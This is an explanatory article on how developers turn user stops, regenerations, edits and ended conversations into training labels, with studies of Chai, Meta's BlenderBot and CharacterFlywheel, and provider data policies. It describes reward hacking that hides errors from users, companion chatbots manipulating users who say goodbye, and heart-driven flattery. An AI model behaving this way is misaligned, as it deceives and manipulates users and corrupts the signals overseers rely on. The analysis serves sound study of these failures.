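# User stops, regenerations and edits as training signals for deployed language models

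## How a stop, a regeneration or an edit becomes training data

Developers first train a language model on a large body of existing text, then adjust it using judgements of its outputs. These judgements commonly come from people the developer pays to compare answers, but they can also come from users of products such as the chatbot ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Users stop a reply halfway, ask for a different one, rewrite a paragraph or turn down a suggested line of code. Some companies log these reactions and train on them.

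An *intervention* is a user action that halts, replaces, edits or overrides a model's output, and the *intervention rate* is the share of outputs that receive one. Interventions are *implicit signals* because the developer reads them as judgements of the output, though nobody asked the user to judge. A thumbs-up or a star rating is *explicit feedback*, which the user gives on purpose. A model trained on interventions can reduce them by making fewer mistakes, but it can also do so by making mistakes that users overlook or by writing in a way that discourages users from objecting. Developers can't tell from the log which of these has happened.

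### What each intervention records and omits

A *stop* halts the output while the model is still producing it. The log records when this happened, so the developer can tell roughly where in the output the user decided not to wait for the rest, but not why. The reply may have gone wrong, the first two lines may have already contained the answer, or the user may have noticed a mistake in their own request. With an *agent*, a model that runs commands and changes files as well as writing text, a stop may also be a precaution against what the model might do next.

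*Regeneration* is a request for another reply to the same prompt. The two replies nearly form a comparison, but the user asked for the second before seeing it and may like it less. Some people regenerate a good poem just to see another version.

An *edit* gives the developer more information than a stop or a regeneration. The user changes part of the output and keeps the rest, which shows where the fault lay and what the user wanted instead. But the developer can't tell from the record whether a change corrected a fact or suited the user's taste, or whether the user read the sentences left unchanged. In a *rejection*, the user turns down an output that the product offers for approval, such as a completion in a code editor or a command that an agent proposes to run. The log also records a rejection when a programmer keeps typing past a suggestion, even if the suggestion was correct.

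A *correcting follow-up* is a message telling the model that its reply fell short. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these messages into four kinds, using a scheme from Don-Yehiya and colleagues: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something the reply left out. At scale, another model has to find these messages. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label them too. Of the turns it marked as feedback, 61% were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Praise was rare and awkward to learn from, because in one of their two collections of conversations, many of the prompts that led to it were attempts to get a model past its safety rules.

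*Leaving* a conversation fits the definition of an intervention least well because it doesn't affect any output. Developers still record it, and some use it to judge the model's replies. Chai, which makes companion chatbots, uses ended conversations as labels alongside regenerated replies. But a user may leave either because they got what they came for or because they gave up.

### Why developers want them anyway

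Few users leave ratings. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose interface asked for one to five stars each time the agent finished a piece of work. Across more than 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users, users rated only about 5% of interactions, leaving 1,747 rated sessions. Those who left ratings sent more messages than those who didn't, but the differences on the other features compared were small, so the users who left no ratings probably ran into much the same failures.

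Interventions avoid this shortage because they happen during real tasks. When a user fixes a line of code to get the work done, the developer gets a record of the fix without anyone doing extra work.

User behaviour predicted satisfaction only weakly in a study by Chen and colleagues. They trained statistical models to fill in missing ratings from 15 features of each session, including the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed its code to a shared repository. The best predictions correlated at 0.29 with the ratings people gave. Predictions made by three large language models from the raw session record correlated at between 0.14 and 0.23. Users also rated the agent about 8% lower when it ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, yet they sent the GPT-5 version 32% fewer messages. Chen and colleagues think that people stopped engaging and gave up earlier. A developer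 who assumed that fewer messages meant fewer problems would have concluded that users were more satisfied with the GPT-5 version.

### From the event to the label

Suppose a user regenerates a chatbot's reply. The product logs the event along with the time, the prompt, the reply and the version of the model that wrote it. The version matters because some training methods work best on *on-policy data*, meaning outputs from the version of the model that the developer is now training.

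The developer then has to decide which output the event is about. In a chat, developers usually choose the latest reply. Liu and colleagues do this too, treating each user message as feedback only on the model's message just before it. If a user realises in their fifth message that the model's second answer was wrong, the complaint counts against the fourth answer. The decision is harder with agents, since one request can set off dozens of actions. Chen and colleagues tied each rating to a "work segment", which covers everything from the user's command until the agent stops acting. An agent that broke something early in a segment and then worked competently for half an hour gets a single rating for the whole segment.

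The developer then labels the outputs. The simplest scheme assigns 0 to an output that drew an intervention and 1 to an output that did not. The 1 is less certain, because it assumes that a user who did not intervene approved of the output. A regeneration can instead yield a *preference pair*, two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as better, if the developer assumes that the reply the user kept is better than the one the user replaced. An edit also yields a pair, with the edited text marked as better. Alternatively, the developer can assign a numerical reward, such as +1 for an accepted suggestion and −1 for a rejected one.

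Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how much this step matters. The experiments used small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) as shopping and customer-service agents, with simulated users, and retrained each agent every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one set-up, the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction, and it counted attempts as successes when the user had politely given up. In one case, the agent bought nothing, the simulated shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks with a confidence of 0.92. Three of the five agents trained this way were retrained on such attempts on their first night. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while agents trained on the true outcomes reached 62.

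A later version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and abstained if not. For two weeks, four of the five agents trained with it performed close to the agents trained on true outcomes. But because clear verdicts are scarce, those four learned from only 10–13% of their own good attempts. By day 60 their performance had declined too, and Kongsilp leaves the cause open.

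### Choosing outputs and changing the model

In the formulas below, x is the prompt (with any earlier conversation), y is a reply, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model π answers x with y.

A *reward model* learns to predict a human judgement or reaction. For interventions it might learn this quantity:

r(x, y) ≈ probability that the user lets y stand

The developer fits a reward model to logged examples and can then use it to score replies that no user has seen. The scores depend on how much of the conversation the model is given. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, a strong language model wrote one reply from the original request alone and another that also took into account the user's complaint about an earlier answer. A reward model given only the request favoured the first reply 81% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the two replies did almost equally well.

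*Best-of-N selection* uses the scores without changing the model. The product samples N replies and shows the one that scores highest:

y* = the reply among y₁, …, y_N with the largest r(x, yᵢ)

When the developer keeps the winning replies as training examples, the method goes by the name of rejection sampling. (The rejecting here is the reward model's, and has nothing to do with users rejecting a suggestion.)

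*Preference training* works from pairs and can do without a separate reward model. In its best-known form, direct preference optimisation, the developer adjusts the model to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ) ] )

Here y₊ is the preferred reply, y₋ is the other reply, and π₀ is the model before this round of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to π₀. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the other.

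*Policy gradient* methods take a reward R for each sampled reply and move the model's parameters accordingly:

change in parameters ∝ R · ∇ log π(y | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which changing the parameters makes y more likely. A positive reward moves them that way, a negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a reward of larger magnitude moves them further.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied a policy gradient to ordinary chat logs with neither ratings nor a reward model. They took the conversation so far (x), the reply (y) and the user's next message (o), and had the model compute the probability of every token in the reply twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message in view. The difference serves as that token's reward:

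Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

If a user asks for a bare yes or no, gets a sentence and complains, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability given the complaint, and training makes them less likely in future replies. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and improved on the other benchmarks in the comparison. About 6,000 other conversations in the collection ended after one prompt and one reply, which left no next message to compute a signal from. Users who left after one answer therefore contributed nothing to training, whether or not they were satisfied.

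### What providers disclose

Companies publish little about which of these events they use, though GitHub discloses the most. Since 24 April 2026, it has trained on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. The data GitHub may collect includes "Outputs accepted or modified by you", thumbs ratings and the code around the cursor. GitHub's list doesn't name rejections, stops or regenerations, but another item, interactions with features such as chat and inline suggestions, could cover them. GitHub does not describe how it turns these data into labels or rewards.

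OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* cover conversations and ratings but don't mention stops, regenerations or edits. OpenAI may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless they opt out. If they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it may train on the entire conversation even after an opt-out. Anthropic lets consumer users of its Claude models choose whether to allow training on their chats and coding sessions. If they give a thumbs rating, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. In *Data usage*, Anthropic rules out training on answers to the satisfaction survey in its coding agent, Claude Code. It also logs "usage patterns" but doesn't specify whether these include interruptions or rejected edits.

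Other policies use even broader wording. Cursor, which makes a code editor, may store "editor actions" and train on them when a user turns Privacy Mode off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "product usage" among the saved activity that Google may use to train its generative models. Either phrase could cover pressing the stop button, but neither establishes that the company trains on stops.

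### How fewer interventions can mean more errors

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what an intervention rate can hide. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, n the chance that the user notices a wrong output, a the chance that a user who has noticed then acts, and f the chance that a user intervenes on an output that was correct. Then:

intervention rate = e·n·a + (1 − e)·f

errors left standing = e·(1 − n·a)

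An *error left standing* is a wrong output that the user does not correct, whether or not they noticed it.

Suppose 30% of outputs are wrong (e = 0.30), and users notice 80% of the wrong outputs (n = 0.80), act on 90% of those they notice (a = 0.90), and intervene on 5% of correct outputs (f = 0.05). Out of 1,000 outputs, 300 are wrong. Users notice 240 of these and act on 216, which leaves 84 with no intervention. They also intervene on 35 of the 700 correct outputs, for a total of 251 interventions, or 25.1% of all outputs.

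Now suppose that training halves one of the quantities and leaves the rest alone.

| What changes | Intervention rate | Errors left standing | Share of untouched outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.1% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| Half as many wrong outputs (e = 0.15) | 15.1% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Users notice half as often (n = 0.40) | 14.3% | 19.2% | 22.4% |
| Users act half as often (a = 0.45) | 14.3% | 19.2% | 22.4% |

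If the reward counts only interventions, the model whose errors users miss scores slightly higher than the model that makes half as many errors. This happens because the better model produces more correct outputs, and users needlessly intervene on 5% of those. If users never intervened on correct work (f = 0), all three changes would lower the intervention rate to 10.8% and earn the same reward.

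The last column suggests that a developer can separate the two models by checking a random sample of the outputs that nobody touched, since 4.9% of that sample would be wrong in one case and 22.4% in the other. This check requires an independent way of knowing which outputs are wrong, and much of the appeal of interventions was that developers could do without one. The table also matters for interpreting results from products. When GitHub added data from Microsoft employees to Copilot's training, it reported "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". A higher acceptance rate for code suggestions means a lower rejection rate, which any row of the table below the first would produce.

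Sometimes n is low from the start, whatever the model does. Kongsilp ran the customer-service agents in a setting where the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they could not tell whether a flight had really been cancelled. The judge correctly read these customers' thanks as approval, but of the 232 conversations it accepted as lessons for the larger model, only 47 had succeeded. The other 80% were failures that the customer had approved. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks these agents completed fell from 23% to 4%. Agents that learned only from true successes also declined, to 13%, and with three runs of each kind the difference is not statistically significant. The high share of failures among the lessons is therefore firmer evidence than the fall in scores. The agents did not learn to hide anything; the customers could not have noticed the failures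 anyway.

Training can lower n or a by itself, even if the model has no intention to deceive and doesn't know it is being trained. Some sampled replies happen to bury a mistake in a long explanation or present a guess confidently, and if users let those replies pass more often, they get a higher average reward. The policy gradient then makes long explanations and confident guesses more likely, just as it would correct answers. Best-of-N selection can have the same effect without changing the model, because a reward model fitted to interventions gives its highest score to the reply users are least likely to challenge. Which route a model takes depends on which is easier to find by chance. Cursor's coding agent Composer, for example, found ways to avoid negative rewards.

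Rewards that span several turns widen the opening. When a developer scores a whole session, the policy gradient credits each message with the rewards that come after it:

credit for message t = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

where r is the reward at each turn and T is the last turn. The user's later behaviour is now part of what training optimises, so anything in an early message that makes the user less inclined to check or object earns reward at every later turn. An early message that all the tests pass might prevent three objections further on, and the update credits the message with all three, whether or not anyone ran the tests.

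## Chai: regenerated replies and ended conversations as labels

Chai Research, a small company, explained early on how it turned user behaviour into labels, which GitHub and the other providers don't do. Its app, Chai, lets people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used regenerations and ended conversations to choose its chatbot's replies, and the results of trying this on live users.

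The chatbot, now an old one, ran on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. The company had trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data made the replies bland. The dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, so a chat with eleven replies appears eleven times, one turn longer each time. For each entry, the company recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user regenerated the reply, and the star rating if there was one.

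### Two rules for labelling a reply

Under the regeneration rule, a reply gets a label of 0 if the user regenerated it and 1, or "engaging" in the paper's terms, if they didn't.

The rule for ended conversations depends on where a reply stands. In a conversation with N replies, reply number i gets the label:

yᵢ = 0 if i > N − K, and 1 otherwise

K is the number of replies at the end of a conversation that the developer labels as bad because the user left. With K = 1, a reply counts as good if the user answers it, and with K = 2, it counts as good if the user sends at least two more messages. Irvine and colleagues got longer conversations with K = 2 and found no benefit in raising K further.

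The rule for ended conversations assigns the same bad labels whether the user stopped because they were bored, because the story had reached a good close, or because it was midnight. Every conversation ends, so the chatbot can't avoid these labels by writing well. Chai said in a blog post about the same system that the average conversation had roughly 11 replies, so with K = 2 nearly a fifth of all replies would get a bad label.

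Such labels can still be useful. If conversations end more often after dull replies than after good ones, a reward model trained on millions of examples will learn the difference. It will also learn to reward anything else that keeps people typing, such as a question at the end of every message.

Chai's reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Given the last part of the conversation, they predicted the label of a candidate reply. The company used these predictions for best-of-N selection, with four candidates for each user message. It did not retrain the chatbot, so the reward model could only pick from replies that the chatbot might have written anyway.

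### What the A/B tests found

In the shorter tests, the company gave some users the chatbot with a reward model and others the same chatbot without one, then tracked both groups for about twelve hours. It measured conversation length as the average number of messages a user sent per session. With 12 million rows of training data, regeneration labels made conversations 20.6% longer and last-reply labels made them 50.9% longer. More data helped in both cases. Choosing from sixteen candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.6%.

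Last-reply labels produced the larger gain partly because the label and the measurement record the same event. A reward model that predicts whether the user will write again should lengthen conversations, as Irvine and colleagues expected. Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the company delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

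A thirty-day test gives a better idea of whether users liked the result. The company assigned groups of new users to the plain chatbot or to one of three reward models, each trained to predict a different event. It then recorded the share of each group still using the chatbot on day 30. The figures below are changes relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Retention on day 30 |
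|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model trained on ended conversations lengthened conversations most but raised retention least, by 12.1%. The one trained on regenerations hardly changed conversation length but raised retention by 24.7%. The margins of error on the retention figures are around 4.5 points each, so the difference between these two is fairly reliable, but the further gain from combining the labels could be chance. A company that chose among the three reward models by conversation length alone would have picked the worst one for retention.

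Irvine and colleagues don't explain the difference. Some replies may keep a person typing without giving them much reason to return the next day. Or regenerations may be the cleaner label, because the user is reacting to one particular reply, whereas people may end a conversation for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

Regenerations fell by about the same amount in all three groups, even though one of the reward models was trained without regeneration labels. The regeneration rate alone would therefore not have distinguished the three systems. The fall was also modest. According to Chai's blog post, users regenerated around 20% of replies across the platform, so a relative drop of 8% leaves the rate a little above 18%.

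Regeneration labels lengthened conversations by 20.6% in the twelve-hour test but by only 3.6% over thirty days. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the short tests included existing users as well as new ones, and the reward models may have differed in size. Neither figure is a reliable guide to what the same labels would do on another product.

The paper is an unfinished company preprint. It gives the gain from setting K = 2 as the placeholder "X%", includes one table twice, and still contains a note to add a hypothesis. The abstract claims that conversations became up to 70% longer, but that number does not appear in the results sections.

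More importantly, the company measured only user behavior. It did not test whether the replies were accurate, whether users felt better or worse after a month, or whether outside readers preferred the selected replies. Accuracy matters less here than it does for a coding assistant, because the chatbots play fictional characters, whose invented details can't be wrong. Wellbeing is therefore the larger omission. Retention is some evidence that users valued the app, but people also return to apps that don't benefit them.

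Conversation length is even weaker evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined which kinds of message came before long stretches of further conversation, using logs from people some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also went on longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may both prompt such messages and stay longer. But a reward model trained on similar logs to predict continuation would learn these correlations and tend to give such messages high scores, regardless of their effect on the user.

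### What a regeneration can mean

Irvine and colleagues assume that a reply the user regenerated was neither satisfactory nor engaging, and that the other replies were reasonable. Chai's blog post describes edits as a sign of even greater dissatisfaction, made by frustrated users who have already tried regenerating several times. On this reading, users were unhappy with about a fifth of the chatbots' replies.

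The star ratings suggest that not every regeneration meant the user disliked the reply. If every one did, we might expect closer to 20% of ratings to be poor. Users gave one or two stars to only 4.7% of the replies they rated, and the top rating of four stars to 84.3%. This evidence is indirect, though. Users rated only about 1% of replies, and someone who dislikes a reply may well regenerate it instead of rating it.

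Users may regenerate a reply out of curiosity about another version, but those who are role-playing have other reasons too. The chatbot's reply often decides what happens next in the story, and a user may want a different twist without thinking the first one was bad, or may want the scene to go the way they had imagined. Irvine and colleagues did not ask users why they regenerated replies, so nobody can tell from their data how common each reason was.

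What the reward model learns depends on why users regenerate replies. If curious users regenerate good and bad replies equally often, their clicks only add noise. If they mostly regenerate surprising replies, because those make them curious about what else might come up, the reward model will learn to score surprising replies lower. The regeneration rate would then fall because the chatbot had become more predictable.

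Training on regenerations raised retention by a quarter, so they can't have been pure noise. They may be most useful for spotting plainly poor replies. Star ratings gave a similar result. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, while one that predicted whether it would get the full four had no clear effect. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding the worst replies matters more than finding the best ones.

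### From choosing replies to retraining the chatbot

According to the timeline on Chai's website, in May 2023 the company used proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method, on the chatbot's underlying model to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". Unlike best-of-N selection, which only chose among the model's replies, this training could make the model more likely to write whatever kept sessions going, including replies it had seldom produced before. A month later Chai deployed a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals, to reduce regenerations and lengthen sessions.

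Chai then introduced preference training on "user preference datasets" in March 2024. A year later, it introduced group relative policy optimisation, which scores several replies to the same prompt against one another. Chai credits the first method with raising engagement by 20% and the second with raising it by 15%. When it began training larger models in November 2025, it said the goal was more revenue and screen time. Chai's *AI Post Training* lists further reinforcement learning on a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, and a talk about "optimizing for user retention".

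These short company announcements don't describe Chai's methods, including which user actions it turned into preference pairs, how it measured engagement, and whether an ended session still counts against a reply. The 2023 paper therefore remains the main source on what the labels were and how well they worked.

In *Blending Is All You Need*, Chai researchers Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that switches at random between three models from one reply to the next, with each model still using the reward-model selection from 2023. They concede that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest", so they measure the time users spend on the app, reasoning that good conversations hold people's attention for longer. The rule for ended conversations rests on the same assumption, and the researchers did not check it against anything other than usage. Meta has used a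 similar continuation signal for its character chatbots.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The assumption looks weakest when a user is trying to leave. Suppose someone writes that they are going to bed, and the chatbot samples four answers. Three wish the user good night, and the fourth hints at a secret the chatbot wants to share. If users write back more often after such hints, the rule for ended conversations will label the hints as good and many of the good-night messages as bad. The reward model will then score the fourth answer above the other three, even if nobody at the company intended that.

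Companion apps do send messages of this kind. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a fixed list. Two people checked each reply for six tactics, such as telling the user that it was too soon to leave, implying that the chatbot would suffer, or carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye.

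At least one of these tactics appeared in 37.4% of the replies from the first five apps. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. Since each conversation had lasted only four exchanges, the tactics didn't depend on a long relationship with the user.

Real users said goodbye in only 11.5% of logged conversations with Flourish and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest. The heaviest users are therefore the most likely to receive these replies.

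De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. The chatbot answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it.

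| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |

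Every manipulative reply kept people on the app longer, but questionnaires linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% answered politely, in a few cases reassuring the chatbot as they left, and 15% objected. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the reply hinting at one more thing made participants more curious but no happier to continue, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

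The hint poses the biggest problem for a developer who trains on user behaviour. It produced the most extra messages by far, and people who read it were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral goodbye. Pleading and grabbing also kept people typing, but made them much more inclined to quit. A developer who tracked both retention and conversation length might therefore remove the pleading and grabbing replies but keep the hint. This is only a guess about real users, because the participants were paid, saw the tactic once, and in the second experiment only imagined having the app.

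*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes something similar among users of real companion apps. Participants reported that their companions ended every turn with another question, even when the conversation had come to a natural stop. One man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, and it asked him to describe the feeling further. Another man's companion asked him, as he left for school, to report back that night. The rule for ended conversations would reward a question like the first companion's whenever the user answered it. But friends ask such questions too, and the participants' accounts can't establish why the chatbots ask them.

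De Freitas and colleagues cannot attribute the manipulative farewells to training on engagement, because they examined finished products from the outside. They leave open whether the replies came from optimisation, developers' instructions to the chatbots, or a side effect of fine-tuning. Comparing the apps doesn't identify the cause either. Chai, which has described training its model to make sessions less likely to end, had the lowest share of manipulative replies among the five apps. That could mean that such training has little effect on farewells, or that the other companies train on similar signals without publishing it. The characters also differed from app to app, and a chatbot that has learned from romantic fiction may beg a user to stay without any reward for doing so.

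A direct test would be to send the same farewells to one chatbot with and without a reward model trained on ended conversations. Chai ran both versions side by side in 2023, but Irvine and colleagues reported only how long people talked, how often they regenerated replies, how they rated them and whether they came back.

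## Meta's character chatbots: predicting whether users continue or react

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) studied BlenderBot, an early chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. They labelled 3.1 million of its replies from August 2022 to January 2023 by what the user did next. Unlike Chai, they had outside readers judge the replies that their reward models picked.

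The simplest label was 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if not, which matches Chai's rule for ended conversations with K = 1. Two other labels counted a reply as good if the user's answer was long enough, with a minimum of five words for one label and twenty for the other. The remaining labels required an answer of at least five words that an existing classifier judged to be in a particular mood. Pang and colleagues also tried counting how many more messages the user sent, as Chai did with K = 2. Their classifier predicted this count with less than 60% accuracy, so they dropped the label.

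### Which signals improved BlenderBot

For each signal, Pang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far and the reply. They then used it to pick the highest-scoring of 20 candidate replies from BlenderBot. Five crowdworkers compared each pick with BlenderBot's ordinary reply, looking for a sensible, engaging and friendly response. The researchers also used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to check 200 replies per signal for other traits, and its judgments matched their own more than 90% of the time.

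In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Lead over ordinary replies | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
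| An answer of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| The same, and not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| The same, and positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The same, and joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing the replies that a classifier rated most likely to get an answer did not improve the chatbot, and it produced the most controversial replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke the user into writing again. The choice may also have depended on tiny differences in score, because the classifier already gave BlenderBot's ordinary replies an average of 0.957 out of 1 for getting an answer.

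The evidence on unfriendliness is weaker. A rise from 9% to 12.5% means 25 unfriendly replies out of 200 instead of 18, which could be chance. The fall in controversial replies under the joy signal, from 34 to 17, is more convincing. However, Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

Predicting whether users would write a long answer gave the largest lead, even though a long answer can be an angry one. Excluding picks that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere raised the lead from 12 points to about 16. The signal therefore seems to have improved most replies but also selected some bad ones.

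Selecting replies with any of the signals raised the share that asked the user for information. Part of this increase did not come from users' behaviour, since picking BlenderBot's most probable candidate also raised the share, to 43%. No live users received the selected replies, so the study doesn't show whether people would have written more.

### From annotators' choices to 15 versions

Meta later built chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, including characters that users create. In March 2026 it described its process for developing them, which it calls CharacterFlywheel. Starting from its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

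The main reward came from paid annotators, not from users' reactions. The annotators chatted with the characters, compared two replies at each turn and picked the more engaging one. They also marked replies that broke a character's instructions and sometimes rewrote them. Meta fitted reward models to the annotators' choices and used them at two stages of training.

Meta began with rejection sampling, training on the best reply to a prompt only if it reached a set threshold. It then ran a small round of preference training, mainly to fix safety and style problems, followed by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning first used an online form of preference training and later a variant of group relative policy optimisation, the method that Chai also adopted. The model wrote only the next reply to a recorded conversation and was scored on that reply alone, so training did not directly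 credit an early message with everything the user did later.

In an A/B test, Meta compared a model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version to one trained on prompts from earlier versions. The model trained on the newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on the company's measure of how deeply users engaged.

Predictions of user reactions played a smaller role. Meta tried classifiers that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. Meta also names regeneration as a signal, but does not list it in its table of tested signals.

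Developers usually train such a classifier to minimise the binary cross-entropy loss:

loss = −s · log p(x, y) − (1 − s) · log(1 − p(x, y))

Here p(x, y) is the predicted probability that reply y to conversation x gets the reaction, and s is 1 if the reply got the reaction and 0 otherwise. The loss is small when the classifier gives a high probability to reactions that occurred and a low probability to those that didn't. The loss doesn't distinguish a reaction to the reply itself from a reaction to something that tends to accompany such replies.

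In a small study, Meta found that both classifiers largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. The classifiers' scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12. Version 12 turned out to be a failure, so the scores seem to have been of little use as a warning.

### Four reasons not to reward the predicted reaction

Meta judged these classifiers unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because of biases that a model could exploit.

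Meta observed that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer but not to the clarifying replies before it, which biases a classifier trained on those reactions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a birthday party, and it asks how old the child is before writing the plan. The classifier scores that question low, even if the plan would have been useless without it, and scores a long plan based on a guess higher. A classifier that predicts whether users continue may have the opposite bias, since people tend to answer questions.

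Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, when chatbots thank people and wish them a good night, so the classifier learns to favour pleasantries and flattery. Meta compares this to the problem OpenAI found in an update to GPT-4o.

Another team at Meta tested training that rewards this kind of approval directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied Meta AI, the company's general assistant, which lets users attach a heart to a reply. The heart is explicit feedback, like a thumbs-up, although the paper calls it an implicit signal. The team used the loss above to train a classifier that predicts which replies will get a heart. Before any chatbot was trained on the classifier's scores, its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that A/B tests found.

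Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Average helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Users attach hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. In the same number of replies, the highest weight produced about 2,080 more that contained "bye". Messages with that word were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the classifier's training data. One high-scoring reply answered a user's greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after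 turn.

The goodbyes can't account for the whole increase in hearts. The assistant also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. Both versions trained on predicted hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. BlenderBot, by contrast, asked for more information when Pang and colleagues selected for responses that users would reply to, so the distortion depends on which event a developer chooses to predict.

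Another bias in CharacterFlywheel's classifiers comes from differences between types of use. If users give a thumbs-up to 4% of replies in romantic role-play and 1% in image generation (invented figures), a classifier can predict well by recognising romantic role-play, without judging the quality of the reply. Earlier turns create a similar shortcut, because a user who has been cheerful for ten messages may well approve of the next reply too. Meta found that its classifiers gave too much weight to earlier mood and too little to the latest reply.

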